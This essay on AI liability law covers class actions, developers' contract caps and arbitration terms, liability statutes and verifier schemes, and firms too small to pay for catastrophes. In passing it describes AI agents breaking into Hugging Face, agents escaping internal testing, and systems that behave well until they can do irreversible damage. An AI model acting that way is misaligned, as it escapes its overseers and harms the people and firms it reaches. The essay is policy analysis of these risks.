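If pricing software overcharges ten million people by $30 each, they lose $300m in total, but none will hire a lawyer to recover $30. A class action solves this by combining their claims. *Artificial Intelligence and Aggregate Litigation* (2026) predicts that AI will make such cases easier in some ways and harder in others. When one algorithm treats everybody alike, the victims have a common complaint. But if a chatbot tells each customer something different, the court may have to examine every conversation.

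Class actions could also help with harms that victims can prove only as a group. In the earlier poisoning example, every victim lost their case because there was only a one-in-three chance that the model had made the difference. A court that considered the victims together could make the developer pay for a third of their total loss, which is the share the model added. Judges have often hesitated to rely on statistics this way, so legislatures would probably have to require it.

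Combining claims doesn't help people whose losses the law doesn't compensate. Ten thousand restaurants that lose trade in a blackout have no better negligence claim than one restaurant does. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, doubts that anyone could sue over AI systems that spread misinformation or interfere with elections. The damage is mostly to institutions that everybody shares.

State attorneys general can bring some of these cases because they don't need an injured client. But the penalties may have little to do with the size of the harm, as in California's suit over the Hugging Face breach. Officials may also lack the money or the desire to sue, which is a common argument for letting private citizens enforce the law.

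People who aren't yet born when a developer acts can sometimes sue later. In *Sindell*, women who had been exposed to the drug DES in the womb sued as adults. But a victim who has to wait a generation may find that the company no longer exists, as the defendants in *Sindell* said was likely for some DES makers. And if a catastrophe prevents future generations from existing, they will never have a claim.

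### Defendants out of reach

A foreign developer may owe damages under the law of the country where its model hurts people, but victims will struggle to collect if the developer has few assets there. Weil suggests treaties under which countries would enforce each other's judgments. Without such treaties, strict rules in one country might also push development into another.

In most countries, the foreign developer is American. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) gives the example of a Southeast Asian company that builds a medical chatbot on an open American model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, patients have a fairly clear claim against the local company, but the American developer's liability is unsettled. Joint and several liability would let patients collect full damages from the local company, but only up to what it can pay.

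Governments are often immune from lawsuits. Weil doubts that waiving immunity would achieve much, because officials respond more to political pressure than to damages. Liability would therefore lose most of its effect if a government took over the leading AI companies, or if the harm came from a government's own use of AI.

| Remedy | No plaintiff or court | No identifiable defendant | No individual claim | No reachable defendant |
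|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class action | No | No | Yes, if the law recognizes the loss | No |
| Suit by an attorney general | No | Only if the state's investigators can trace the system | Yes, for penalties and court orders | Only if the company has business or assets to lose there |
| Market-share liability | No | Yes, if the products are nearly identical | No | No; the missing company's share goes unpaid |
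| Joint and several liability | No | Yes, if the victim can identify one contributor | No | Yes, if another contributor is within reach |

### Safety research and races

Even a developer that expected to pay for all the harm its own models did would spend too little on safety research, because the results also help its rivals. Suppose that a new way of testing models would cost $50m to develop and would save each of five developers $20m in expected damages. The research is worth $100m to the industry, but no developer will spend $50m to save itself $20m. Liability helps a little, since it gives all five a reason to adopt the method once somebody has paid for it. Weil looks to prizes, public subsidies and philanthropy to get the research done.

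One AI developer's carelessness can also hurt its rivals. Trout expects that a serious AI accident would damage the whole industry's reputation, and compares it to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The developer that caused the accident would bear only part of that loss.

Races between developers pose a similar problem. Weil describes a developer that publishes details of its model and training, which helps slower companies catch up. The leaders then hurry and take less care. If one of them causes a disaster, the victims can sue that company, but Weil thinks it would be neither feasible nor appropriate to hold the first developer liable for setting off the race. The prospect of damages still gives each company some reason not to hurry, though it may not be enough if the company expects the winner to take the whole market.

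### Whether suable harms can stand in for the rest

Liability might indirectly reduce harms that leave no one to sue, because some precautions against harms that lead to lawsuits also work against these. For example, a test environment with no route to the internet prevents break-ins like the one at Hugging Face. A developer that installs one to avoid lawsuits over such break-ins might also prevent an escape that ends in a catastrophe.

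Suppose that such an environment costs $10m, saves the developer $12m in expected damages and halves the risk of catastrophe. The developer will pay for it, even though nobody could sue over the catastrophe. But suppose the developer could instead spend $1m on a filter that stops only the clumsy break-ins that victims notice. The filter saves $11m in expected damages and leaves the risk of catastrophe unchanged. The developer comes out $10m ahead with the filter and only $2m ahead with the secure environment, so it buys the filter. It won't add the secure environment afterwards, because that would cost $10m and save at most another $1m in expected damages.

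In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil accepted that developers might eliminate the warning signs and leave the catastrophic risk much as it was. The outcome depends on how far the risk of harms that no one can sue over falls when a developer reduces the risk of harms that people can sue over, which he calls the elasticity between them. The indirect effect works only if the cheapest way to avoid lawsuits also makes a catastrophe less likely, and developers expect enough lawsuits to make it worth paying for.

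Developers may have too little reason to fear a lawsuit if the most dangerous systems behave well until they can do irreversible damage. Daniel Filan raised this possibility when he interviewed Weil for AXRP. Weil replied that such a system, or a slightly different version of it, might act too early and fail, so developers would still have to fear a lawsuit. But he conceded that he doesn't know how often catastrophes would come without a near miss, and said that other policies would be needed for those that do.

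Even when a precaution reduces both risks, the developer will spend no more on it than it expects to save in damages, however many lives the precaution might save.

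## Contract terms that move losses onto customers

A developer's own customers know whom to sue if something goes wrong, but to use the model, they had to accept terms of service that limit what the developer will owe them.

### What customers agree to

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply to individuals outside Europe, offer ChatGPT "as is". OpenAI makes no promise about how well the product works, and users accept the risk of relying on its answers. The terms exclude indirect losses, such as profits a user misses because of a wrong answer, and cap liability for anything else at what the user paid in the previous 12 months or $100, whichever is greater. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) exclude direct losses as well, then cap whatever a court might still allow at six months' fees or $100. A subscriber who pays $20 a month could therefore recover at most $240 from OpenAI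 and $120 from Anthropic.

Businesses get somewhat better terms. In an agreement that took effect in May 2025, OpenAI promised them that its services would work largely as documented. It capped its liability at 12 months' fees, except for gross negligence (an extreme lack of care) or willful misconduct. Its current business terms, dated 1 January 2026, keep the 12-month cap, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* set the same cap but make no exception for gross negligence.

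Most of these contracts also contain indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's legal costs and damages when an outsider sues it. The figures for Google's consumer terms come from ConductAtlas.

| Terms | Most the developer owes the customer | Outsiders' claims the customer must cover | Outsiders' claims the developer must cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, consumer (January 2026) | 12 months' fees or $100 | Any claim over its use, if the customer is a business | None |
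| OpenAI, business (May 2025) | 12 months' fees | Claims over its applications, its content or a breach of the agreement | Intellectual property |
| Anthropic, consumer (October 2025) | 6 months' fees or $100 | Any claim over the user's use | None |
| Anthropic, business (June 2025) | 12 months' fees | Claims over its inputs or prohibited uses | Intellectual property |
| Google, consumer | 12 months' fees or $200 | Claims over unlawful use or a breach of the terms, if the customer is a business | None |
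| Google, business | 12 months' fees, or $5,000 for free services | Claims over its applications or data | Intellectual property |
| Meta, Llama 4 license (April 2025) | No set amount, but nothing for lost profits or indirect losses | Any claim over its use or distribution of the model | None |

An indemnity from an individual is worth little. A criminal who used Claude to write malware would owe Anthropic the cost of the victims' lawsuits, but he probably couldn't pay. Meta's license has a similar weakness, because the people who download its open-weight model may have no assets.

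Developers do protect customers against one kind of third-party claim, copyright suits. By the end of 2023, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and others had promised paying customers this protection, according to JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers*. Anthropic's promise covers suits over both its training data and its model's output, and the fee cap doesn't apply to it. Google Cloud presented its promise as giving businesses the assurance they need to use generative AI. So developers will take on uncapped liability if it helps sell the product, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic promises to cover customers whose use of a model leads to injuries or a cyberattack.

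### A $50m loss under a fee cap

Suppose a manufacturer builds its factory's control software on a developer's model and pays $500,000 in fees over 12 months. An error by the model costs the manufacturer $10m in equipment repairs and $40m in profit lost while the factory is closed. The contract's exclusion of lost profits removes the $40m from what the manufacturer can recover, and its cap of 12 months' fees reduces the remaining $10m to $500,000.

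The manufacturer bears the other $49.5m, unless its own insurance pays or it can pass some of the loss to its customers through similar terms. If it had paid the $500,000 evenly over two years, the cap would be $250,000. To recover anything from the developer, it must prove that the developer broke the agreement or was negligent.

The cap also reduces the developer's incentive to spend on safety. A precaution that lowered the chance of this accident from 10% to 5% would prevent $2.5m of expected loss but save the developer only $25,000.

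There is a reasonable case for such caps. Even a 1% chance of owing $50m would cost the developer $500,000 on average, as much as it earned from the customer that year, so without a cap it might have to double its price. The manufacturer also knows it has put the model in charge of a factory, and can install a manual shutdown. A customer that bears its own losses has a reason to take such precautions and to pay less for a dangerous model.

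This works only if customers can tell which models are dangerous. A manufacturer that buys a model can test it on the manufacturer's own tasks, but can't inspect the training or find out how the model will behave in situations nobody has tested. If the manufacturer can't tell a careful developer from a careless one, it will pay both the same price, and the careful developer will earn nothing extra for its care.

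### Arbitration and class-action waivers

OpenAI requires individual users to take most disputes to arbitration, a private hearing with no judge or jury, unless they opt out within 30 days of opening an account. Users also give up the right to join a class action. Anthropic's business terms include an arbitration clause and a class-action waiver. Its consumer terms have neither and send disputes to the courts in San Francisco.

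In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that federal arbitration law overrode a California rule that made many class-action waivers unenforceable. Plaintiffs' lawyers responded with mass arbitration, in which they file thousands of individual claims together. Because the company usually pays most of the fees for a consumer's arbitration, it can owe millions of dollars before an arbitrator hears any of the claims.

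OpenAI's terms reduce that pressure. When the same lawyers bring 25 or more similar claims within 90 days, one arbitrator hears up to 50 of them together for one set of fees. If each proceeding cost $3,000, the total would be $15m for 5,000 separate claims but $300,000 for the same claims in 100 batches.

Courts don't always enforce terms that group customers' arbitration claims. In *Heckman v. Live Nation* (2024), a federal appeals court refused to enforce Ticketmaster's arbitration terms, partly because rulings in a few test cases could bind customers who had taken no part in them. OpenAI's terms look easier to defend because each claimant is a party to the batch that decides her claim.

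In September 2025, a Texas mother in one of the chatbot suits told a US Senate subcommittee that Character.AI had forced her family's case into arbitration. She said the company relied on terms her son had accepted at 15, which also capped its liability at $100. Minors can usually cancel their contracts, but a company can argue that an arbitrator, not a court, must decide whether they have done so.

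Relatives who sue over a death are in a stronger position. In California, a wrongful-death claim belongs to the relatives, and courts generally don't hold them to an arbitration agreement that only the dead person signed, except in medical malpractice cases. If the dead person was a minor, the heirs can also cancel the contract.

### Limits that courts and statutes set

OpenAI and Anthropic both choose California law for their US consumer terms. That law voids contracts that excuse a company from responsibility for its own fraud, willful injury or violations of law. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), the California Supreme Court held that a company also can't cap the damages it owes for willful injury, but that parties can still limit damages for an ordinary breach of contract.

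Courts treat gross negligence similarly. In *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (2007), a 14-year-old girl had drowned at a city summer camp after her mother signed a form releasing the city from liability. The court held that the form couldn't excuse gross negligence. Anthropic's cap may therefore protect it no better than OpenAI's does if the company is grossly negligent.

A court can also refuse to enforce a term as unconscionable, usually only if the customer had no real chance to bargain and the term is unreasonably one-sided. A $100 cap on damages for a death would be hard to defend. But the manufacturer in the example is a business that could have hired a lawyer, asked for a higher cap or bought from someone else, so a court would probably enforce the fee cap against it for ordinary negligence.

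Contract terms can help a developer even when a court wouldn't enforce a cap on liability. When OpenAI answered the Raine family's suit in November 2025, it argued that Adam Raine had broken its rules, including the requirement that users under 18 have a parent's permission. It also pointed out that users agree to rely on ChatGPT at their own risk. A jury that accepted such arguments could find that the user misused the product and blame the developer less.

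European consumers have more protection. Under the UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015, a business can't exclude or limit its liability to consumers for death or injury caused by its negligence, and unfair terms don't bind consumers. A 1993 EU directive lists terms that courts may treat as unfair, including those that exclude liability for death or injury and some that force consumers into arbitration. EU product-liability law also prevents manufacturers from using contracts to escape liability to people their products injure. OpenAI publishes separate *Europe Terms of Use* for individuals in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. These laws mostly protect individuals, so they would do little for a business customer such as a manufacturer with a $50m loss.

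### People who never agreed to the terms

A contract generally binds only the people who agreed to it. Suppose the model's error also causes an explosion that does $200m of damage to the factory's neighbors. The neighbors never accepted the developer's terms, so no fee cap or arbitration clause applies to them. If they can prove their case, the developer may owe them the full $200m.

The developer could then try to recover that money from its customer. Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement, a business must cover third parties' claims related to applications it builds on OpenAI's models, and the fee cap doesn't limit that duty. So OpenAI would owe the manufacturer at most $500,000 for the manufacturer's own losses but could ask it for $200m.

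In practice, OpenAI would collect much less. If the manufacturer had $30m left after the accident, OpenAI would still have to pay the other $170m. It might not get even the $30m, because California courts usually don't read a general indemnity as covering a company's own active negligence. Anthropic asks for less in its business terms. Its customers must cover claims related to their inputs or to prohibited uses, except to the extent that those claims arise from Anthropic's own violation of law or breach of the agreement.

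Even a small chance of having to pay such an indemnity could make deployers more careful. A manufacturer that might lose its remaining $30m has a reason to add safeguards around the model, though it cannot make the model itself safer. When a developer's agents escape during internal testing, there may be no customer to indemnify the developer.

Some victims of a catastrophe would also be the developer's customers. OpenAI's arbitration clause covers any claim "arising out of or relating to" its services, so the company could try to apply it to a cyberattack victim who had once used ChatGPT for something unrelated. Disney made a comparable argument in 2024, after a woman died of an allergic reaction to a meal at a restaurant in one of its resorts. The company said her husband had to arbitrate because he had once signed up for its streaming service, then dropped the argument after public criticism.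 Courts often refuse to apply an arbitration clause to a dispute unrelated to the contract, but a victim might have to spend months arguing the point.

If a model's failure caused a long blackout, the fee cap would limit what the electricity company that had bought access to the model could recover. Restaurants that lost trade would have no contract with the developer and usually no negligence claim. The developer's largest bills would come from strangers who suffered injuries or property damage. It would need a statute to limit those claims, because its terms of service can't.

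## Statutes that widen, cap or waive developers' liability

A legislature can increase or reduce what a developer owes to strangers. In the formula for the firm's costs, a law that makes a case easier to prove raises s, the chance that a suit succeeds. A law that compensates more kinds of loss raises r. A cap on damages works like a reduction in A, the firm's reachable assets, because it limits what the firm can be made to pay (US law caps nuclear operators' liability in this way). Immunity reduces s to zero for the claims it covers. Lawmakers have recently proposed both expanding and limiting liability, so a developer deciding how much to spend on safety also has to guess what the law will be at the time of any harm its model causes.

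### Laws that make developers easier to sue

The EU has widened liability the most. Its revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. A victim has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless. Once she has presented a plausible claim, a court can order the developer to hand over evidence, and if the developer refuses, the court presumes a defect. If the technology's complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, the court can also presume it once she shows that it is likely. The developer can rebut these presumptions. The previous directive let countries cap a producer's total liability for identical products with the same defect at €70m or more, but the new one does not.

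The directive would still miss much of the cost of a catastrophe. Only individuals can claim, and mainly for death, injury, lost data and damage to property that isn't purely for business use. A hacked company gets nothing, and neither does a restaurant that loses trade in a blackout. In most countries, a developer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, a defense well suited to novel failures.

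The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It would have helped people and businesses bring fault-based claims by letting courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a developer's or deployer's fault had caused what the system did. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. Riedenstein (2025) reports in *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* that the European Parliament declined to challenge the withdrawal. A hacked European company therefore still depends on its own country's rules for such claims.

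The closest US equivalent is the AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025 to make AI systems products under federal law. Victims could sue developers for defective design or failure to warn, and OpenAI could no longer argue that ChatGPT is a service. The bill would also stop developers from unreasonably limiting this liability in contracts with deployers. It went to the Senate Judiciary Committee and has not become law.

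States have mostly made smaller changes. Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. If Hugging Face sued OpenAI in California, OpenAI couldn't defend itself by arguing that its agents acted autonomously, but it could still dispute causation and foreseeability. A Rhode Island bill, S 358, would have gone much further by making developers strictly liable for some injuries to people who weren't using their models, but the legislature didn't pass it in 2025.

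### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of very expensive models to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties and comparable disasters. If a violation caused harm, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for a repeat violation. For a model trained with $1bn of computing power, the first penalty could have reached $100m. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024.

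A year later he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It caps penalties at $1m, even for incidents that kill more than 50 people or do over $1bn in damage, according to *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025). If that penalty were all a developer stood to lose, a precaution that lowered the chance of such an incident from 10% to 5% would save it only $50,000 in expected penalties.

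SB 53 limits what the state can collect for a violation to $1m, but victims can still sue for their full losses in tort. They may find it easier to prove breach of duty, because a jury could treat a developer's failure to follow its own published framework as evidence of carelessness. Schwarcz and Wolff support the move away from liability because they doubt that insurers could price many AI risks well enough to make developers safer, and they expect mandatory reports to supply data that insurers and regulators lack.

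### Whether Congress will displace state law

Congress could override state AI laws but has so far declined to. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state statute.

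Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. DLA Piper warned in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that the draft could override three state laws on frontier developers. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, called federal preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

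In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers regarding transparency about catastrophic risk, independent auditing and incident reporting. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the targets, and says the bill preserves generally applicable laws. Those include ordinary tort law, so victims could presumably still sue.

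That exception matters because courts sometimes treat a tort judgment as a kind of regulation. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a patient sued after a heart catheter burst during surgery. The US Supreme Court held that federal law barred his claims, because federal regulators had approved the device and a damages award would have added a state requirement to the federal ones. If a statute didn't clearly preserve tort claims, an AI developer that had passed a federal assessment could try the same argument.

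LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the FRONTIER Act was referred to a House committee on the day it was introduced, and it was still there in September. Both it and the AI LEAD Act will lapse if they haven't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Unless Congress acts before then, state tort law will still apply in full at the start of 2027.

### How an independent verification organization works

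Some lawmakers would rather have private experts check a developer's precautions before an accident than leave a jury to judge them afterwards. An independent verification organization (IVO) is a private body that a government approves to make these checks. The government sets the level of safety it wants and decides who is qualified to verify it, while the IVOs choose the tests and compete for developers' business. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) traces the idea to Gillian Hadfield's "regulatory markets" and Dean Ball's "private governance", which a nonprofit called Fathom turned into model legislation.

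The FRONTIER Act would require a developer with revenue above $5bn and at least $10bn of AI development spending over three years to hire a licensed IVO and give it access to unredacted records, staff and systems. At least every six months, the IVO would send the developer and the Commerce Department a report covering both released models and those in internal use. The developer would have 14 days to describe its corrections, and the IVO another seven to judge whether they were adequate. If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend work on the model. A developer that refused to cooperate would face penalties of up to $1m a day for each violation.

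The standard is low, however, because the developer's precautions need only ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with $50bn in expected benefits and $10bn in expected catastrophic losses would meet it, even if the developer refused to spend $1bn on a precaution that would have prevented $9bn of those losses. A developer that bore the full cost of catastrophes would pay for that precaution.

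The bill would protect the IVO but give the developer no immunity for passing. According to *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed IVO only for death or serious injury, and only with clear and convincing evidence of willful misconduct. An IVO that carelessly approved a dangerous model might lose its license but wouldn't owe the victims anything.

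### What happened to California's liability shield

California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney first proposed it in March 2025, would have let developers voluntarily seek certification from a private body approved by the attorney general. If a certified model later injured someone or damaged property, the certification would have been a complete defense unless the misconduct was intentional.

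The defense also covered businesses that used the model. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) gives the example of a company that notices serious safety problems in certified self-driving software, uses it anyway and kills a pedestrian. The family could not have sued either the company or the developer. The committee also noted that Fathom, the bill's sponsor, hoped to become one of the certifying bodies.

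McNerney agreed to replace the defense with a presumption that a certified developer had used reasonable care, which a victim could rebut. The presumption would have made little difference in most negligence cases, because the victim already has to prove that the developer was careless. Later versions of the bill, summarized in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), dropped the presumption too.

The official record shows that Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026, without the liability shield it once contained. Weil had written in July that the whole bill had failed. Under the enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reprints, an audit that follows an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI. A plaintiffs' lawyers' group that opposed the original shield had pointed out that courts could already consider such evidence. Developers don't have to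 hire an IVO, and the state has until January 2028 to decide who qualifies as one.

A 2026 Connecticut law kept a weaker form of protection. It lets the state's consumer-protection department approve up to five verifiers for a pilot program, according to Connecticut General Assembly (2026). Mondaq's *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Legislation* calls the program a voluntary safe harbor (statutory protection for firms that meet a stated standard) and reports that participants gain a legal presumption. Weil expects this to help companies in court but not to protect them fully.

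| Law or bill | Must developers use a verifier? | Effect on a victim's lawsuit | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813, March 2025 version | No | Certificate defeats claims for injury and property damage, except over intentional misconduct | Abandoned |
| SB 813, May 2025 version | No | Court presumes reasonable care until the victim offers contrary evidence | Abandoned |
| SB 813 as enacted | No | Audit counts as evidence | Signed; takes effect in January 2027 |
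| Connecticut pilot | No | Presumption in the company's favor | Enacted |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes, the largest | No immunity for the developer; near-total immunity for the verifier | In a House committee in September |

### Whether a shield is a good bargain

Supporters of IVOs argue that AI changes too quickly for legislators to write technical rules. Fathom praises the FRONTIER Act because competing verifiers could improve their methods while the government kept the power to revoke their licenses. A liability shield gives developers a reason to volunteer for verification. After SB 813 lost its shield, TechNet, a technology trade group, complained that the proposed system "lacks clear incentives", according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026).

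A liability shield can make people safer if lawsuits are weak and certification is strict. In the earlier example, a $6m precaution cuts the chance of a $200m harm from 10% to 5%. If victims can expect to recover only 40% of their losses, the developer expects to pay $8m in damages without the precaution and $4m with it, so it won't spend the $6m. But if the precaution earns a certificate that blocks all claims, the developer will spend $6m to avoid the whole $8m. Expected harm then falls from $20m to $10m. Victims as a group are also better off, because their expected uncompensated loss falls from $12m to $10m.

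The result is very different if lawsuits work well and certification is lax. Suppose that victims recover in full, and the certifier requires only $4m of testing and paperwork, which lowers the chance of harm to 9%. Without a shield, the developer would buy the $6m precaution and have to pay for the remaining $10m of expected harm. With a shield, it would spend only the $4m needed for the certificate, leaving victims with $18m of expected harm and no compensation.

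Weil objects that a liability shield gives developers an incentive to do only what earns the shield, rather than to reduce risk generally. If engineers discover a new danger after certification, fixing it would not reduce their company's liability. The Judiciary Committee added that businesses using a certified model would have a reason not to look for problems, since knowing about them could make later harm look intentional.

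Competition among verifiers could also lower the standard, because developers would usually choose and pay their own. Weil compares this to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which competed for business from the companies whose securities they rated. A government could revoke the licenses of lenient verifiers, but to recognize leniency it would need much of the expertise it had hoped to get from them. SB 813 forbids designated IVOs from accepting payments that depend on the result, but a developer can still choose one known to be more lenient. Weil would give the job to insurers, who lose money if they approve a careless developer.

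Giving developers immunity takes nothing from the victims of a catastrophe that leaves nobody to sue, because they would never have had a usable claim. A legislature could therefore offer developers immunity from ordinary lawsuits in exchange for strict precautions against catastrophe. People with ordinary claims would bear the loss. Under the original SB 813, if a certified chatbot had encouraged someone to commit suicide, the family would generally have had no case.

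## Developers that cannot pay for what they cause

Even if no contract or statute blocks a victim's claim, the victim can collect only what the developer has. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) explains how this limit changes an injurer's behavior before any accident happens. Someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm treats the accident as if it would cost $30,000, because he can't lose more than that. The same is true of a large company if the harm it might cause exceeds its assets. Shavell's example is an electricity company with $100m in assets that decides to build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage.

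### Harm beyond the firm's assets

A judgment-proof firm takes only as much care as would be appropriate for a loss equal to its reachable assets, A, even if every victim sues, wins and is entitled to full compensation.

Suppose a developer has $150bn in assets and a 0.1% chance each year that one of its models causes $1tn of harm. A precaution costing $400m a year would halve that chance, preventing $500m of expected harm a year (0.05% of $1tn), so society should want it. But the developer can't lose more than $150bn, so the precaution would save it only $75m a year (0.05% of $150bn), and it doesn't spend the $400m. The precaution would pay for itself only if the developer had more than $800bn in assets.

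Developers have even less incentive to take precautions that limit the size of a disaster. Suppose a developer could install a system that shuts down runaway agents quickly enough to reduce the loss from $1tn to $200bn. The system would save society $800m a year on average, but it would save the developer nothing because a bill for either amount would bankrupt it.

The developer may also run models that it should not run. Suppose the model in the example earns $300m a year. Without the precaution, it causes $1bn a year of expected harm, of which the developer expects to pay $150m. The developer therefore expects to gain $150m a year by running it, while society as a whole can expect to lose $700m.

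### Why negligence can work better than strict liability

Taking the precaution that a court requires removes a developer's liability under negligence, but only lowers its chance of having to pay under strict liability. The developer therefore saves more by taking the precaution under negligence. Shavell shows that a firm with large enough assets may, for this reason, take proper care under negligence even when it couldn't pay for the whole loss.

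If p₀ is the chance of disaster without the precaution, p₁ the chance with it, and A the developer's assets, the precaution cuts the developer's expected liability by (p₀ − p₁)A under strict liability and by p₀A under negligence. In the example, the $400m precaution becomes worthwhile for the developer once it has $800bn in assets under strict liability, or $400bn under negligence.

| Developer's assets | Saving under strict liability | Saving under negligence | Does it buy the $400m precaution? |
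|---|---|---|---|
| $150bn | $75m | $150m | No |
| $500bn | $250m | $500m | Only under negligence |
| $900bn | $450m | $900m | Yes |

This counts against proposals to make AI developers strictly liable, but it applies only to precautions that a court knows to require.

The ranking also depends on whether care costs money or effort. Shavell assumed that it costs effort. MacMinn's *On the Judgment Proof Problem* (2002) finds that when care costs money, strict liability produces more of it than negligence does. The difference matters because money spent on care is no longer there for victims to collect if the firm goes bankrupt, so the firm in effect gets a discount on care at their expense. Trout points out that this hardly matters for rare disasters. In the example, the discount is 0.05% of $400m, or $200,000 a year, which is far too small to change any answer in the table.

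A developer that couldn't pay for a disaster also has little reason to insure against it. If it didn't take the precaution, a fair premium for $1tn of cover would be $1bn a year, and $850m of that would pay for harm that the developer could otherwise leave its victims to bear. Shavell shows that a firm concerned only with its average costs would buy no cover. A firm that dislikes risk would buy some, but only if its assets were above a certain level. This is the reason for proposals to make insurance compulsory.

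### What the developers have

In mid-2025, Trout asked whether each leading developer could absorb an unexpected $20bn bill, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet and Meta clearly could. xAI looked fairly safe because Elon Musk backed it, but OpenAI and Anthropic might have gone bankrupt unless investors rescued them. Anthropic was then worth about $60bn and had annualized revenue of about $2bn.

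Those startup figures are now badly out of date. In October 2026, Anthropic published a prospectus for a stock-market listing, which it updated in November. It had about $132bn in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss as $895 billion computing commitments raise IPO concerns* (2026). Its net loss for the first nine months of the year was $104bn, but Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* reported that $94bn of this was an accounting charge related to its financing agreements. Anthropic had issued notes that convert into shares, and their value rose along with the company's. Its operating loss in the third quarter was $567m, on revenue of $17bn.

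Anthropic then received about $79.4bn from the listing, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, and The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) reported another $26bn from a private share sale. That brings the total to about $237bn, less whatever it has spent since September. It would now comfortably pass Trout's test.

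Alphabet's assets exceeded its liabilities by more than $400bn at the end of 2025, and Meta's by more than $200bn. Alphabet made about $132bn in profit that year, so it could pay $20bn from less than two months' profit. SpaceX now owns xAI, as Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) noted, and raised $86bn when it listed in June 2026. OpenAI is harder to judge because it is still private and hasn't published comparable accounts. It had roughly $60bn of investors' money in October 2025, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*.

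Anthropic has shown that it can pay a large but ordinary claim. In 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5bn, or about $3,000 for each of some 480,000 books, to settle a class action by authors who said it had downloaded pirated copies of their work. The Decoder reported that the company was partly funding the settlement from its own resources. The settlement equals about eight days of Anthropic's revenue at its rate in the third quarter of 2026.

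Anthropic's potential liability was much larger than that settlement. US copyright law allows up to $150,000 for each work that a defendant willfully infringes, so damages could in theory have reached $72bn, far more than Anthropic had at the time. The authors settled for about 2% of that amount. They might not have won the maximum at trial, but they had little to gain from a judgment that the company couldn't pay.

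### Set against a catastrophe

A $20bn loss is small compared with the disasters that worry AI researchers. In 2020, the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated that COVID-19 would cost the United States about $16tn. Nearly half was lost output, and the rest was the value they put on deaths, lasting illness and damage to mental health. An engineered pandemic could do comparable harm.

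| Company | Available figure | What it measures | Share of a $1tn loss | Share of a $16tn loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Over $400bn | Assets minus liabilities, end of 2025 | About 40% | 2.5% |
| Anthropic | About $237bn | Cash and short-term investments in September 2026, plus money from selling shares in November | 24% | 1.5% |
| Meta | Over $200bn | Assets minus liabilities, end of 2025 | About 20% | 1.3% |
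| SpaceX, owner of xAI | $86bn | Money from its June 2026 listing | 9% | 0.5% |
| OpenAI | About $60bn | Investors' money, October 2025 | 6% | 0.4% |

The figures measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the companies reliably, and those for SpaceX and OpenAI probably understate what the companies have. But none of them comes close to $1tn. A court wouldn't award the full $16tn for a pandemic, since negligence law leaves out much of the lost trade and most of the value of life to those who die. Even a quarter of that, $4tn, would be several times the combined total for all five companies in the table. Insurance is unlikely to fill the gap. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

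Trout, who had earlier argued the opposite, was surprised to conclude that developers' inability to pay was not the industry's main problem. Weil still treats it as central. Much of the disagreement comes from the size of the harm each considers. Trout chose $20bn because insurers could cover it. The leading developers can now pay that much, but not $1tn.

### Whether a high share price helps

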